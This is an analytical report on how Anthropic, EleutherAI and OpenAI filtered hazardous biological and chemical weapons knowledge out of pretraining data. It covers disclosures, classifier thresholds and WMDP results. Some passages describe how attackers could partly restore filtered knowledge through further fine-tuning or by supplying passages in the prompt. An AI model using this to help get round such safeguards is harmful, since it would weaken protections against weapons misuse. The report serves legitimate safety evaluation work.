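Chen and colleagues describe the corpus they filtered only as "a model's pretraining dataset". They don't say what its sources were, how many documents or tokens it contained, or when Anthropic collected the text. They tested the models on prose, code and mathematics, so the corpus presumably included all three, but a reader cannot tell how much of it was scientific literature.

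Without knowing the composition of Anthropic's corpus, other developers cannot judge whether their own data are similar enough for its results to apply. A filter has more to remove from a corpus rich in biology papers than from one made up of general web pages, and it may also remove more legitimate science.

The replacement text raises the same difficulty, because Chen and colleagues don't describe the "larger initial pool" it came from. If the added documents resembled the corpus as a whole, most of them would have had nothing to do with biology or chemistry, and the filtered model would have seen less science than the unfiltered one. If the pool was rich in science, the added documents could have made up for the loss. The team found no significant drop in ordinary chemistry and biology ability, which would be more impressive in the first case because the filtered model would have seen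 less text on those subjects.

The team needed labelled data for the fine-tuned classifier, and harmful documents for the FastText classifier and both versions of its canary model. It also compiled a list of hazardous names for string matching. The post also doesn't identify the source of any of these. The only labelled documents with a stated origin are the synthetic ones that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote for the F1 test.

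Anthropic's general descriptions of its training data don't identify the sources used in Chen and colleagues' experiment. The *Anthropic Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models quotes Anthropic's account of its web crawler, which follows website owners' instructions on crawling and doesn't access password-protected pages. The Stanford researchers conclude that the company's privacy documentation does not clarify the data sources for Claude 4. Even a full list of those sources would not show what the experiment used, since Chen and colleagues don't connect it with any particular Claude model.

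### What OpenAI disclosed about the gpt-oss corpus

OpenAI disclosed less than Anthropic about its classifier but more about its corpus. The gpt-oss model card describes a text-only dataset of "trillions of tokens" focused on science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), coding and general knowledge. The models' knowledge ends in June 2024. The card does not list the datasets or break the corpus down by subject. "Trillions" means at least two trillion, more than three times the 550 billion tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but it sets no upper limit.

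The cutoff date also helps show whether a model could have seen a benchmark during training. Li and colleagues released the WMDP questions publicly in March 2024, three months before the gpt-oss data end, so OpenAI's corpus could contain the questions and answers unless its filter removed them. An outsider who gets a high WMDP score from gpt-oss would have to consider whether the model understands the biology or has seen the test. When O'Brien and colleagues looked for WMDP questions that a model can answer from the options alone, they included Llama 3.3 among their test models because its reported cutoff of December 2023 came before the benchmark's release. Nobody can make the same check on Anthropic's models, because the post has no date for the data.

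The card mentions CBRN filtering only for pretraining. OpenAI post-trained the models on problems from coding, mathematics, science and other fields, and its description of those problems doesn't mention a filter for hazardous content, though it may have applied one. Models can also learn facts in post-training, so a complete account of the data would cover both stages.

### How downsampling differs from filtering

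Wallace and colleagues don't name the biology-related pretraining datasets that OpenAI downsampled by a factor of about two, or give their number or size.

Downsampling requires knowing only that a dataset is about biology, so it can be done without a classifier, threshold or definition of harm. If OpenAI dropped half the documents at random, the proportion of hazardous papers within each dataset would be about the same afterwards.

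Random removal is a poor way to eliminate a particular fact. If ten documents in a dataset contain the fact, randomly removing half the dataset leaves five of them on average, and the chance of removing all ten is (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. A filter that catches 98% of hazardous documents, as the *Deep Ignorance* blocklist did on its test papers, would remove all ten about 82% of the time if its errors were independent. In practice they would not be independent, because ten documents that phrase the fact in the same unusual way could all get past the filter. Random removal avoids this problem because it ignores phrasing, but it also removes half of the harmless documents.

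A CBRN filter is meant to remove specific hazardous knowledge while leaving the rest of biology in place. Downsampling reduces the model's exposure to biology in general, including the ordinary laboratory skills someone would need to use hazardous knowledge. Using both is reasonable, particularly for a model whose weights the developer cannot take back.

It is also unclear what OpenAI did to the datasets. Developers often train a model on high-quality text more than once, so "downsampled" could mean that OpenAI repeated the biology datasets less often without dropping any documents. Every fact would then still be in the corpus, but the model would have had fewer chances to learn it.

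Wallace and colleagues are also unclear about the scale of the reduction. In the caption of a chart comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, which OpenAI trained without the same downsampling, they write that gpt-oss had half as much biology-related pretraining data. The true reduction was probably smaller, because OpenAI halved only several datasets, and general web pages contain biology too. They discuss the comparison under a heading about "filtering" biology data, although the difference they describe between the two models is the downsampling. A reader skimming the paper could mistake the result for a test of the CBRN filter.

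### What California's disclosure law added

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to post a summary of their training data on their websites. According to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111*, the law applies to generative AI systems released since the start of 2022 and made available to Californians, whether or not they pay. It seems to cover both the gpt-oss and Claude models.

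Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), a law firm alert, lists the twelve kinds of information that the law requires developers to disclose. They include the datasets' sources or owners, the number of data points and the dates of collection. Developers must also disclose whether they cleaned, processed or modified the data, and for what purpose. A developer would naturally mention a CBRN filter here, since it modifies the data for a purpose. No item directly covers hazardous content.

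OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's systems in five short paragraphs. It says OpenAI processes data with a variety of techniques "to improve the performance and accuracy of our models". It doesn't mention safety, CBRN filters or hazardous content, even though the gpt-oss model card gives safety as the reason for the filter. The summary names no datasets. It describes the data as trillions of tokens of text, images, audio and audiovisual material, which doesn't fit the text-only gpt-oss models, and refers readers to the system cards for more. This legally required summary is less informative about the gpt-oss filter than the model card, which OpenAI published voluntarily five months before the law took effect.

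Anthropic's summary is longer, but it seems to add little on this subject. Goodwin reports that neither company identifies specific datasets. The processing it describes in Anthropic's summary concerns privacy, such as tools that obscure sensitive data. Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, a blog post critical of the company, quotes Anthropic as giving the size of its data as "billions of tokens". He considers this far too low, since Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. He also complains that Anthropic doesn't explain how it filters its data. He still rates the summary as possibly the best among the large developers.

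The law is partly at fault. Johnston points out that AB 2013 requires developers to disclose the date they first used a dataset, but not whether the data include information about biological weapons or how they filtered the dataset. A company can therefore answer every question without mentioning its CBRN filter. The law also requires only a "high-level summary", and Goodwin notes that the statute doesn't define how detailed this must be and that California has issued no guidance on this. The firm expects other developers to model their summaries on those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

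## What was disclosed about thresholds and the share of text removed

The threshold a developer chooses largely determines what share of the corpus the filter removes. O'Brien and colleagues published both numbers for most versions of their filter. Chen and colleagues published a threshold but not the share removed, and OpenAI published neither for gpt-oss.

### Why 0.939, 0.5 and 0.0105 are not comparable

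*Deep Ignorance* used a threshold of 0.0105 for its usual two-stage filter and 0.5 for a more lenient version. These can't be compared with Anthropic's threshold of 0.939 to tell which filter was stricter, because each classifier has its own scale.

The scale of the scores depends on how the developer trained the classifier. About 34% of ModernBERT's training documents contained proxy knowledge. With twice as many harmless examples in training, it would probably have given the same web pages lower scores, and a threshold of 0.0105 would have removed fewer of them. Chen and colleagues don't report the mix of examples used to train their classifier, so readers can't correct for the difference. O'Brien and colleagues describe ModernBERT's scores as probabilities, but they don't report testing whether about one in a hundred documents scoring 0.01 contains proxy knowledge.

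The two classifiers also score different things. ModernBERT scores only documents that the blocklist has flagged, and only for biological material. It scores long documents in chunks, while Anthropic's post doesn't describe how its classifier handled them. Only the thresholds 0.0105 and 0.5 can be compared, because both apply to ModernBERT.

The two teams also chose their thresholds differently. O'Brien and colleagues settled on 0.0105, which removed about 5% of the annealing documents, and did little further tuning to avoid overfitting. The share removed seems to have guided their choice. Chen and colleagues selected 0.939 after training models on data filtered at several thresholds and comparing how much harmful knowledge and useful ability each model lost. They don't report the other thresholds they tried. They also don't mention using separate sets of questions to choose the threshold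 and to report the result, and a threshold picked for its good scores on one set may do slightly worse on new questions.

### How much each filter removed

The shares in the table come from O'Brien and colleagues. The document counts are those shares multiplied by the sizes of the two corpora, about 410 million and 89 million documents.

| Filter | ModernBERT threshold | Removed from pretraining | Removed from annealing |
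|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist alone | None | 8.42% (34.5 million) | 9.36% (8.3 million) |
| Blocklist, then ModernBERT | 0.0105 | Not given | 4.96% (4.4 million) |
| Blocklist, then ModernBERT | 0.5 | 0.94% (3.9 million) | 2.02% (1.8 million) |

The blocklist alone removed about one in twelve pretraining documents. Adding ModernBERT as a second stage, with a threshold of 0.5, reduced that to fewer than one in a hundred and kept nearly 31 million more documents in the corpus.

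Using the blocklist alone has the same effect as setting ModernBERT's threshold to zero, since every flagged document is then removed. Raising the threshold can only reduce the number removed, so 8.42% and 9.36% are the most this pipeline can remove. Anthropic's classifier scored every document, so its filter has no such limit and would remove the whole corpus at a threshold of zero.

According to the annealing figures, ModernBERT scored 22% of the documents that the blocklist flagged above 0.5, 31% between 0.0105 and 0.5, and 47% below 0.0105. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.0105 therefore multiplied the number of removed documents by only about 2.5.

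A threshold of 0.5 removed 11% of the flagged pages in the pretraining corpus, the same share that Llama had classified as proxy knowledge in its sample of flagged web pages. The two results are not independent, since ModernBERT was trained partly on Llama's labels, but they suggest that a threshold of 0.5 roughly reproduces Llama's classifications. At 0.0105, the filter also removes many pages that ModernBERT scores as probably harmless, which fits the team's stated preference for removing too much over missing hazardous text.

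One cell of the table is empty because the paper doesn't give the share of pretraining documents removed by the 0.0105 threshold, though the team trained and released a model that used it throughout. The share must lie between 0.94% and 8.42%, which is 3.9 million to 34.5 million documents.

### Documents and tokens

All of these shares are percentages of documents, but a model is trained on tokens, and documents vary greatly in length. In the annealing mixture, academic texts from Semantic Scholar make up 35% of the documents and 23% of the tokens. Web pages make up 23% of the documents and half of the tokens.

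Most of the removed annealing documents came from these two sources. The blocklist removed 8.3 million documents, which would be about 6% of the annealing tokens if they were all academic texts of average length and about 20% if they were all average web pages. The published figure of 9.36% falls between these estimates.

The removed documents were probably also longer than average for their source, because a longer text has more chances to contain two listed terms and more chunks that might score above the threshold. An experiment by O'Brien and colleagues gives a rough idea of their length. To test whether an attacker could restore a filtered model's knowledge with the removed text, they took the 80,000 annealing documents that ModernBERT scored highest. These averaged about 1,900 tokens each (about 150 million in total), while the average document in the mixture has about 560.

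If every removed document were that long, the blocklist would have removed about 31% of the annealing tokens. This estimate is probably too high, since the chunk rule favours long documents most strongly at the top of the ranking, but the share of tokens removed could still be well above 9.36%.

The length of the main part of pretraining is another clue to the share of tokens removed. If a filter removes a fraction *f* of the tokens, a model must go through the remaining text 1/(1 − *f*) times to reach the original token count. Removing 8.42% of the tokens would require 1.09 passes, and removing 20% would require 1.25. O'Brien and colleagues describe "slightly more than one epoch" (full pass over the data) of training, which fits a share near 8% better than one near 20%. If they had reported the exact number of passes, readers could have calculated the token share.

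### What the discarded fraction reveals about a filter

The discarded fraction limits how precise a filter can be. Precision depends on three quantities:

precision = recall × prevalence ÷ discarded fraction

Even a filter that catches every hazardous document has poor precision if it removes far more documents than are hazardous. If one document in 10,000 contained information useful for making a weapon, a filter that removed 1% of documents would be wrong about at least 99% of those it removed, whatever its F1 score on a test set.

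In *Deep Ignorance*, if 11% of the pages that the blocklist flagged contain proxy knowledge, as Llama's labels suggest, then the blocklist removed about 3.9 million such pages and more than 30 million harmless ones. The 3.9 million pages are just under 1% of the pretraining corpus, which is about what a perfect filter would have removed. The filter version with a threshold of 0.5 removed 0.94%, though not necessarily the same pages.

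The share of text removed from a whole corpus can also be much smaller than the share removed from one subject. The blocklist removes one web page in twelve but may remove more than half of ordinary biology papers. Its published precision and recall on labelled documents imply that it flagged about 53% of the harmless ones. Most of the harmless documents were general biology papers or rewritten versions of them. The rate for biology was probably higher than 53%, because the other harmless documents covered subjects such as economics and physics, where listed terms should be rarer.

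In EleutherAI's blog post on the study, O'Brien and colleagues write that the blocklist removed a significant amount of text with little harm to most benchmarks, which led them to see underfiltering as the more common problem. They expect better filters to remove far less. In the paper, though, they acknowledge that removing so much data could affect a model in ways that standard benchmarks don't capture. This caveat deserves more weight, because tests of general knowledge and common sense have few questions on specialised immunology or virology, where the losses would be concentrated.

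A filter could remove 0.1% of a corpus and still miss most of the hazardous text, so a small discarded fraction doesn't prove that a filter is good. The fraction is most useful alongside the trained model's results on tests of hazardous knowledge.

### The figures that Anthropic and OpenAI did not publish

Chen and colleagues do not report what fraction of the text they discarded at the 0.939 threshold or at any other threshold they tried. They must have known roughly how much they removed, because they had to replace it. They also observed that an overly aggressive filter does most of its damage to chemistry and biology, so readers would naturally want to know the amount.

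The omission also makes the result harder to reuse. A developer with a different classifier cannot use the 0.939 threshold. If the fraction of text removed were known, the developer could rank documents by its own classifier's scores and remove the same share from the top. This would be a sensible starting point, though it would not reproduce Anthropic's filter, since the two classifiers would rank documents differently and the two corpora would contain different amounts of hazardous text.

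OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss doesn't give a threshold or the share of text removed. The only related figure is a downsampling factor of about two for biology datasets, whose size is unpublished. Halving them would have removed about 0.5% of the corpus if they made up 1% of it, or about 5% if they made up 10%, in addition to whatever the CBRN filter removed.

### How the developers replaced the removed text

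Chen and colleagues replaced the removed text with other text from their larger initial pool, so the filtered model read some text that the unfiltered model never saw. The post doesn't give the size of that pool, which readers would need to calculate the fraction removed. It also doesn't define "example", the unit in which the team matched the two datasets. If an example is a passage of fixed length, the two models trained on the same number of tokens, but if it is a whole document and the removed documents were longer than their replacements, the filtered model trained on fewer.

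O'Brien and colleagues instead kept the total number of training tokens the same, though the share of biology in them fell. When they filtered with the blocklist alone, they added no new text and kept training on what remained. If the removed pages were of average length, the model trained on about one in eleven of the surviving pretraining documents twice.

For the filter that used ModernBERT in the annealing phase, the team replaced removed documents with ones that the blocklist had flagged but ModernBERT had cleared, to keep the share of scientific text about the same. This choice is sensible because such documents are close to the filtered subject but probably harmless.

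It is unclear where the replacements came from. ModernBERT cleared 4.40% of the documents in the annealing mixture and removed 4.96%. The cleared documents were already staying in the mixture, so using them as replacements would have meant including them twice, and some of them three times if the team matched the number of documents. The other obvious source is the 34.5 million pages that the blocklist had removed from the pretraining corpus. The model had not yet seen these pages, and most of them would have passed ModernBERT. But the team's compute estimate for this filter includes no ModernBERT run over the pretraining corpus, which suggests that the replacements came from the annealing mixture. If so, the model saw some harmless biology text more than once, which may have offset some of the loss.

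### Inconsistencies in the *Deep Ignorance* account

*Deep Ignorance* reports enough figures and definitions for readers to check them against one another, and a few don't agree. Besides the discrepancies in the keyword ratio and the count of annealing documents mentioned above, there are others in the rule for flagging documents and the names of the filters.

O'Brien and colleagues give two thresholds for sending a document to the classifier, and the two conflict for documents with exactly two listed terms. They first write that a document goes on to the classifier if it contains "two or more" terms, but a few sentences later they write that the pipeline takes no further action on documents that do not contain "more than two". The published shares don't show which rule was used, because the 91.58% of pretraining documents that passed and the 8.42% that the blocklist removed add up to 100%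 under either rule. The code probably uses "two or more", since that wording also appears in the appendix and in EleutherAI's blog post. The conference version still contains both wordings.

The difference could matter to anyone rebuilding the filter, since documents with exactly two matches may be a large share of those flagged. Neither wording makes clear whether one term used twice counts as two. If it does, a news story that repeats the name of a disease would be flagged; otherwise it would pass. The paper's pipeline diagram gives a third version, in which a single listed term sends a sentence to the classifier, though this is presumably a simplification.

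The name "Weak Filter" has two meanings. In the main text, it refers to a hybrid that uses the blocklist alone during pretraining and adds ModernBERT during annealing. In the appendix and on EleutherAI's model page, "weak" describes the filter used in a single stage of training, so a model can have a strong filter in pretraining and a weak one in annealing. Another model has the weak filter in both stages.

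The hybrid's name is misleading. Across both stages, the blocklist alone removed about 8.6% of all documents, and the hybrid removed about 7.8%. The two filters treat the first 500 billion tokens identically and differ only in the last 50 billion. EleutherAI's blog post rounds the blocklist's share up to about 10% of the training data.

The confusion extends to the paper's list of released models, where the team marks the models it tested in the main experiments. It marks the model with the weak filter in both stages but not the hybrid, although the main text describes tests of the hybrid. The mark is probably in the wrong row, because on an 868-question version of the WMDP-Bio test, the score reported for the "Weak Filter" is within one question of the hybrid's and twelve questions away from the other model's. A researcher who relied on the mark would download a model trained on different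 data from the one tested, and the paper does not report the share of pretraining documents removed for that model.

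## What the studies reported about the filters' effects

A model trained on filtered data may do badly on biology questions because it is too small to have learned much biology, or because its corpus contained little biology even before filtering. The only direct way to tell whether the filter lowered the score is to train the same model on unfiltered data and compare the results.

Chen and colleagues and O'Brien and colleagues both measured their filters' effects by training pairs of models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. A gap between the two models' scores comes from the filter, the text that replaced the removed documents, or chance. Even two models trained on identical data would score slightly differently, because training usually starts from random values and takes documents in random order. OpenAI published no unfiltered version of gpt-oss and compared it with another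 of its models instead. That comparison is weaker evidence of the filter's effect.

### The 33% reduction at Anthropic

Chen and colleagues measured harmful knowledge with multiple-choice questions from WMDP. The unfiltered model answered 33.7% correctly and the filtered model 30.8%. Guessing would earn 25%, so they calculated how much of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing the filtered model kept:

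(30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 ÷ 8.7 = 0.67

The filtered model lost one-third of its margin over chance, which is the 33% reduction in the post's summary. Accuracy itself fell by 2.9 percentage points, or about 9% of its original value.

Subtracting the chance level is still reasonable. A model with no relevant knowledge would score about 25%, so a perfect filter could have lowered the score by at most 8.7 points. Without the subtraction, even a complete loss of knowledge would look like a drop of only 26%.

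The experiment measured the filter's effect on a model that had little knowledge of the subject even without filtering. If a model can answer some of the questions and guesses at random on the rest, a score of 33.7% means that it can answer about 12% of them, and a score of 30.8% means about 8%.

Both scores have a margin of ±0.4 points, which the post doesn't define. If the margins are standard errors and the two scores vary independently, the 2.9-point fall has a standard error of √(0.4² + 0.4²), or about 0.57 points, and a 95% interval of about 1.8 to 4.0 points. Chance is then an unlikely explanation for the fall.

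The relative figure is less certain because both the 5.8 and the 8.7 are subject to error. Its standard error is about 5.5 percentage points, so the 95% interval is roughly 22% to 44%. If the ±0.4 is already a 95% interval, the range is about 28% to 39%.

The true uncertainty is probably larger than either range. A model that scores 33.7% on all 3,668 WMDP questions has a standard error of about 0.8 points from the choice of questions alone, and reducing that to 0.4 would take about 14,000 questions. The published margin must therefore reflect something else, perhaps how much the score varied when the team changed the worked examples in the prompt. If both models answered the same questions, part of the error from the choice of questions cancels out, but calculating how much requires the results for each question. The margin may also leave out variation between training runs.

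### The undisclosed model size

Chen and colleagues say only that they ran this test "at a medium model size". They don't give the number of parameters or training tokens. This limits what other developers can learn from the result, because a filter's effect may depend on the model's size.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested how the effect of filtering changes with model size. They used medical knowledge as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered educational web text. Their largest model trained with document filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model would with about one-thirtieth of the compute. When they removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, that fraction fell to less than 1/7,000. Both kinds of filtering became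 more effective as the models grew.

If the same pattern holds for CBRN knowledge, Anthropic's result for a medium-sized model understates the effect its filter would have on a larger one. But this is a considerable extrapolation, because a model with 1.8 billion parameters is small by commercial standards, and medicine is a much broader subject than weapons, with far more text to remove.

Rathi and Radford also tried multiple-choice tests on their smaller models but abandoned the tests because the unfiltered models scored too low to show whether filtering had any effect. Anthropic's unfiltered model did better, but it scored only 8.7 points above chance, so filtering could not lower its score by much.

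### Anthropic's tests of useful abilities

The team checked five abilities that the filter was supposed to leave alone: prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge as measured by MMLU, and the chemistry and biology questions within MMLU. For MMLU, Chen and colleagues used the same relative score as for WMDP. For prose and code they used perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text:

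score = 2 − (filtered perplexity ÷ unfiltered perplexity)

A score of 1 means no change, and a filtered model whose perplexity is 3% higher scores 0.97. The post doesn't specify how the team scored mathematics.

On four of the five tests, filtering did no apparent harm. On the fifth, mathematics, filtering lowered the score at some thresholds and raised it at others, which looks more like chance than an effect of the filter. If the filter were removing useful mathematical text, the score should drop steadily as the threshold falls, and there is no obvious reason why removing text about weapons would improve a model's mathematics.

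At the 0.939 threshold, Chen and colleagues found no significant drop on any of the five tests, but this does not rule out a real drop. If the scores for useful abilities are as uncertain as the relative WMDP score, a 5% loss could easily go undetected. Such a loss would matter most in chemistry and biology, which the team found most vulnerable to an overly aggressive filter.

### *Deep Ignorance* on three versions of WMDP-Bio

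O'Brien and colleagues trained each of their models on 550 billion tokens. The models have 6.9 billion parameters each and use the same architecture as EleutherAI's earlier Pythia 6.9B. The team scored them on three versions of the biology benchmark.

The full version has 1,273 four-option questions. The "robust" subset has the 868 that remained after the team removed questions other models could answer from the options alone. In the "cloze" version, the model never sees the four options side by side. A program measures the probability the model assigns to each answer, corrects for length, and counts the most probable answer as the model's choice. This works for 1,076 of the questions, because the others depend on seeing all the options, as with "Both A and C".

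| WMDP-Bio version | Questions | Unfiltered | Blocklist alone | Hybrid filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1,273 | 52.79% | 39.91% | 41.16% |
| Robust subset | 868 | 42.97% | 35.37% | 33.99% |
| Cloze | 1,076 | 36.34% | 24.44% | 26.77% |

The hybrid filter adds ModernBERT only in the annealing phase. With either filter, the model's score fell on every version of the test. On the cloze version, the model trained on blocklist-filtered data scored slightly below the 25% expected from guessing.

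The figures vary a little within the paper. The unfiltered model's score on the robust subset is 42.97% in one table, 43.20% in two others and 43.55% in a fourth, which corresponds to 373, 375 and 378 correct answers. The blocklist model's overall score is given as 39.91%, but its separate scores for guessable and robust questions imply 199 and 301 correct answers, a total of 500 out of 1,273, or 39.28%. These discrepancies don't threaten the main finding, but they suggest that readers should ignore gaps of a point or so, such as the one between the blocklist and hybrid models.

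The best evidence that the fall is real is that it appeared in all four models the team trained with different combinations of the two filters. They scored between 34.0% and 36.8% on the robust subset and between 24.4% and 26.8% on the cloze test. The models apparently share two pretraining runs, so they are not four independent experiments, but even the best scored more than six points below the unfiltered model on the robust subset.

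Among the four models, removing more text also did not clearly increase the effect. The filter that used ModernBERT at both stages kept many pages that the blocklist alone would have removed, yet its model scored 35.25% on the robust subset and 25.74% on the cloze test, compared with 35.37% and 24.44% for the blocklist model. The extra documents that the blocklist removed probably taught the model little of what WMDP-Bio tests, which fits the earlier estimate that most of them were harmless.

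O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether the filtered model did worse because the filter had removed multiple-choice exercises, leaving it less practised at such tests. They trained the unfiltered and hybrid models further on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents from MMLU's training set, after applying the blocklist to them. Both models gained about two points on the robust subset, so the gap between them stayed close to ten points, and lack of practice doesn't explain the lower scores.

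### General knowledge in the *Deep Ignorance* models

The team used four standard tests to check whether the filters had damaged other abilities.

| Test | What it measures | Unfiltered | Blocklist alone | Hybrid filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge in 57 subjects | 44.92% | 43.21% | 44.82% |
| PIQA | Common sense about physical objects | 76.44% | 75.73% | 76.88% |
| LAMBADA | Predicting the last word of a passage | 47.08% | 47.29% | 54.05% |
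| HellaSwag | Choosing a plausible continuation | 55.75% | 55.90% | 55.78% |
| Average | | 56.05% | 55.53% | 57.88% |

The hybrid-filtered model's average score was 1.8 points higher than the unfiltered model's, but the lead shrinks to 0.1 without the LAMBADA test. The LAMBADA gain is itself doubtful, because another table in the paper gives the unfiltered model 51.87% on that test, nearly five points higher than its score in this comparison. O'Brien and colleagues don't explain the difference.

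The averages also hide a loss on MMLU, where the blocklist model scored 1.7 points lower than the unfiltered model. On Anthropic's relative scale, that is about 9% of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing. O'Brien and colleagues report in their abstract that they observed no harm to "unrelated capabilities", which is consistent with this loss if it is mainly in biology, a subject MMLU includes. The team therefore also scored the models on MMLU without four biology-related subjects, and separately on high-school and college biology. Their written summary of these results limits the claim of no net harm to abilities outside biology. The blocklist probably removed more than half of ordinary biology papers, so a developer should look for the damage in biology.

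### Both studies on one scale

Chen and colleagues' formula for Anthropic's models also works for the *Deep Ignorance* scores, because all the tests have four options, so guessing would score 25%. The last column shows what share of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing was removed by the filter.

| Study and test | Filter | Fall in points | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, WMDP | Fine-tuned classifier | 2.9 | 33% |
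| O'Brien and colleagues, full WMDP-Bio | Blocklist alone | 12.9 | 46% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, full WMDP-Bio | Hybrid | 11.6 | 42% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, robust subset | Blocklist alone | 7.6 | 42% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, robust subset | Hybrid | 9.0 | 50% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, cloze | Blocklist alone | 11.9 | 105% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, cloze | Hybrid | 9.6 | 84% |

Measured in percentage points, the filter in *Deep Ignorance* had four times as large an effect on the full benchmark as Anthropic's filter. The relative effects are much closer, at 46% and 33%, and the difference between them may not be real, since each figure has a standard error of about six percentage points.

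The relative scale makes results from strong and weak models look comparable, but it also magnifies small changes in weak models. A drop of 2.9 points from the unfiltered model's score of 52.79% in *Deep Ignorance* would be a relative reduction of only 10%. The 105% reduction in the cloze row is also an artefact, because the filtered model scored just half a point below chance, which is well within the noise.

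The studies also differed in scope. Chen and colleagues filtered for all four kinds of CBRN weapon and don't specify which parts of WMDP they tested on, whereas *Deep Ignorance* covers only biology. The *Deep Ignorance* models had also trained on a large set of question-and-answer exercises before the test, and Chen and colleagues mention no such training. Comparing the fractions of text removed would help explain a difference in effect, but Chen and colleagues haven't published theirs. For these reasons, the table can't show which filter was better.

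Neither study used a model as knowledgeable as those that people commonly download. O'Brien and colleagues tested several open-weight models of similar size to theirs on the full WMDP-Bio benchmark. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72.43%, and OLMo 2 7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, scored 67.32%. These models trained on far more text than the *Deep Ignorance* models. It is unknown whether a filter would remove 40% or 50% of their margin over guessing, although the trend Rathi and Radford found with model size is encouraging.

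### Further training and information in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the effect of filtering lasts by training their models further on the WMDP forget collection, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models regained some of the knowledge but resisted the training better than models protected by circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. The team reports a more than tenfold improvement over earlier safeguards.

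The team also tested the effect of harmless further training. Companies often adapt open models to their own documents, and earlier research had found that this can accidentally undo safeguards. When the team trained its models on Wikipedia text, circuit breaking soon stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on proxy knowledge didn't change. This makes sense, since text with no virology in it cannot teach a model virology, though it can disturb a safeguard that hides knowledge the model still has.

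O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, because someone who could run a hundred steps could run several thousand more for little extra money. They expect the shortage of good training texts to be the larger obstacle. They also describe their results as a lower bound on what a determined attacker could recover.

Chen and colleagues did not test further training and list it as future work. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), which studied models trained on protein sequences instead of text, found that the effects of filtering could be reversed relatively easily. This result may not carry over to language models, but it is a reason not to treat the *Deep Ignorance* result as a general property of filtering.

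Filtered models could still use information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from abstracts in the forget collection. In the closed-book version, the model had to answer from memory, and in the open-book version, the prompt included the passage with the answer. The filtered models lacked the specialist facts but did well on the open-book version, where they could find the answer in the passage.

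Circuit breaking did reduce the models' ability to use such passages, so the team recommends combining it with filtering. None of the combinations held up when the team both trained a model further and supplied the passage. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model's ability to use supplied passages is less of a problem than it may seem when the information comes from a web search, since a person could run the same search without the model. They even see it as an advantage for a company that keeps its model on its own servers, because the company could give only trusted researchers access to a database of dual-use papers.

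### OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o4-mini

OpenAI's evidence comes from comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini. Wallace and colleagues observed that the two models perform similarly on general tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition. Because OpenAI had downsampled the biology data for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, they expected o4-mini to do better in biology. They first trained o4-mini to stop refusing requests, using the same mixture of data as for gpt-oss, so that refusals would not hide what it knew. The two models then scored about the same on the biology tests, and Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss's performance in biology was "not off trend".

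Wallace and colleagues write that filtering "did not lead to easy wins", meaning that it did not make the model noticeably weaker in biology. They also suggest that an attacker might gain little by giving gpt-oss more biology text, since o4-mini was trained on more of it and was no better at biology.

This comparison is much weaker than a test with paired models. The two models may differ in size, design and post-training, any of which could offset the effect of having less biology data. GPQA also includes biology questions, so matching the models on GPQA partly matches them on the ability being studied. The change to the data was also probably small, in which case a null result would be expected. Even with half as many biology papers, the training data would still repeat most of the important facts many times.

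The comparison tests the CBRN filter only if o4-mini's data did not go through that filter too. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) describes o4-mini's data processing in the same general terms as the GPT-5 card, so it is unclear whether the filter was applied.

If o4-mini's data also went through the CBRN filter, its comparison with gpt-oss tests only the downsampling. This is more likely, because OpenAI already had the filters from GPT-4o, and Wallace and colleagues attribute the result in their caption to "bio downsampling" alone. If o4-mini's data was not filtered this way, gpt-oss had both the filter and the downsampling, and the similar scores would suggest that the two together had little effect on the abilities tested. In either case, the comparison provides no evidence that the CBRN filter worked.

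Wallace and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that putting the documents the filter removed back into training could make gpt-oss more capable than their other methods did. They did not try this, though it would have been the closest thing to a test of the filter short of pretraining a second model. The caveat is also hard to reconcile with their suggestion that extra biology text would not quickly help an attacker, unless the removed documents are more useful to an attacker than ordinary biology text.

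### WMDP as both target and yardstick

Anthropic and the *Deep Ignorance* team both used WMDP to define what their filters should find and to measure whether the filters worked. The *Deep Ignorance* team built its filter from WMDP's forget collection, which includes the papers behind the test questions. Its open-book and closed-book questions came from the same collection, so they are not an independent check either. Anthropic used WMDP questions to evaluate both its classifiers and its trained models.

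This overlap probably makes the filters look more effective than they are against hazards in general. A filter built from the papers behind a test is good at removing the text that teaches the answers. It may miss an equally dangerous subject that the test's writers left out, and the test would not show this.

The overlap has the opposite effect in the experiments on further training. The team trained its filtered models on the forget collection, which contains the literature behind the WMDP test. An attacker with less suitable texts would probably recover less of what WMDP measures, which makes the resistance that O'Brien and colleagues reported more impressive.

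Rathi and Radford offer some evidence that the effect of filtering does not depend on this kind of overlap. They tested their filtered models on existing medical exams from India and the United States and labelled their training text by a separate method. The models scored close to chance, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. But the result concerns ordinary medicine, which is much easier to define than knowledge useful for weapons.

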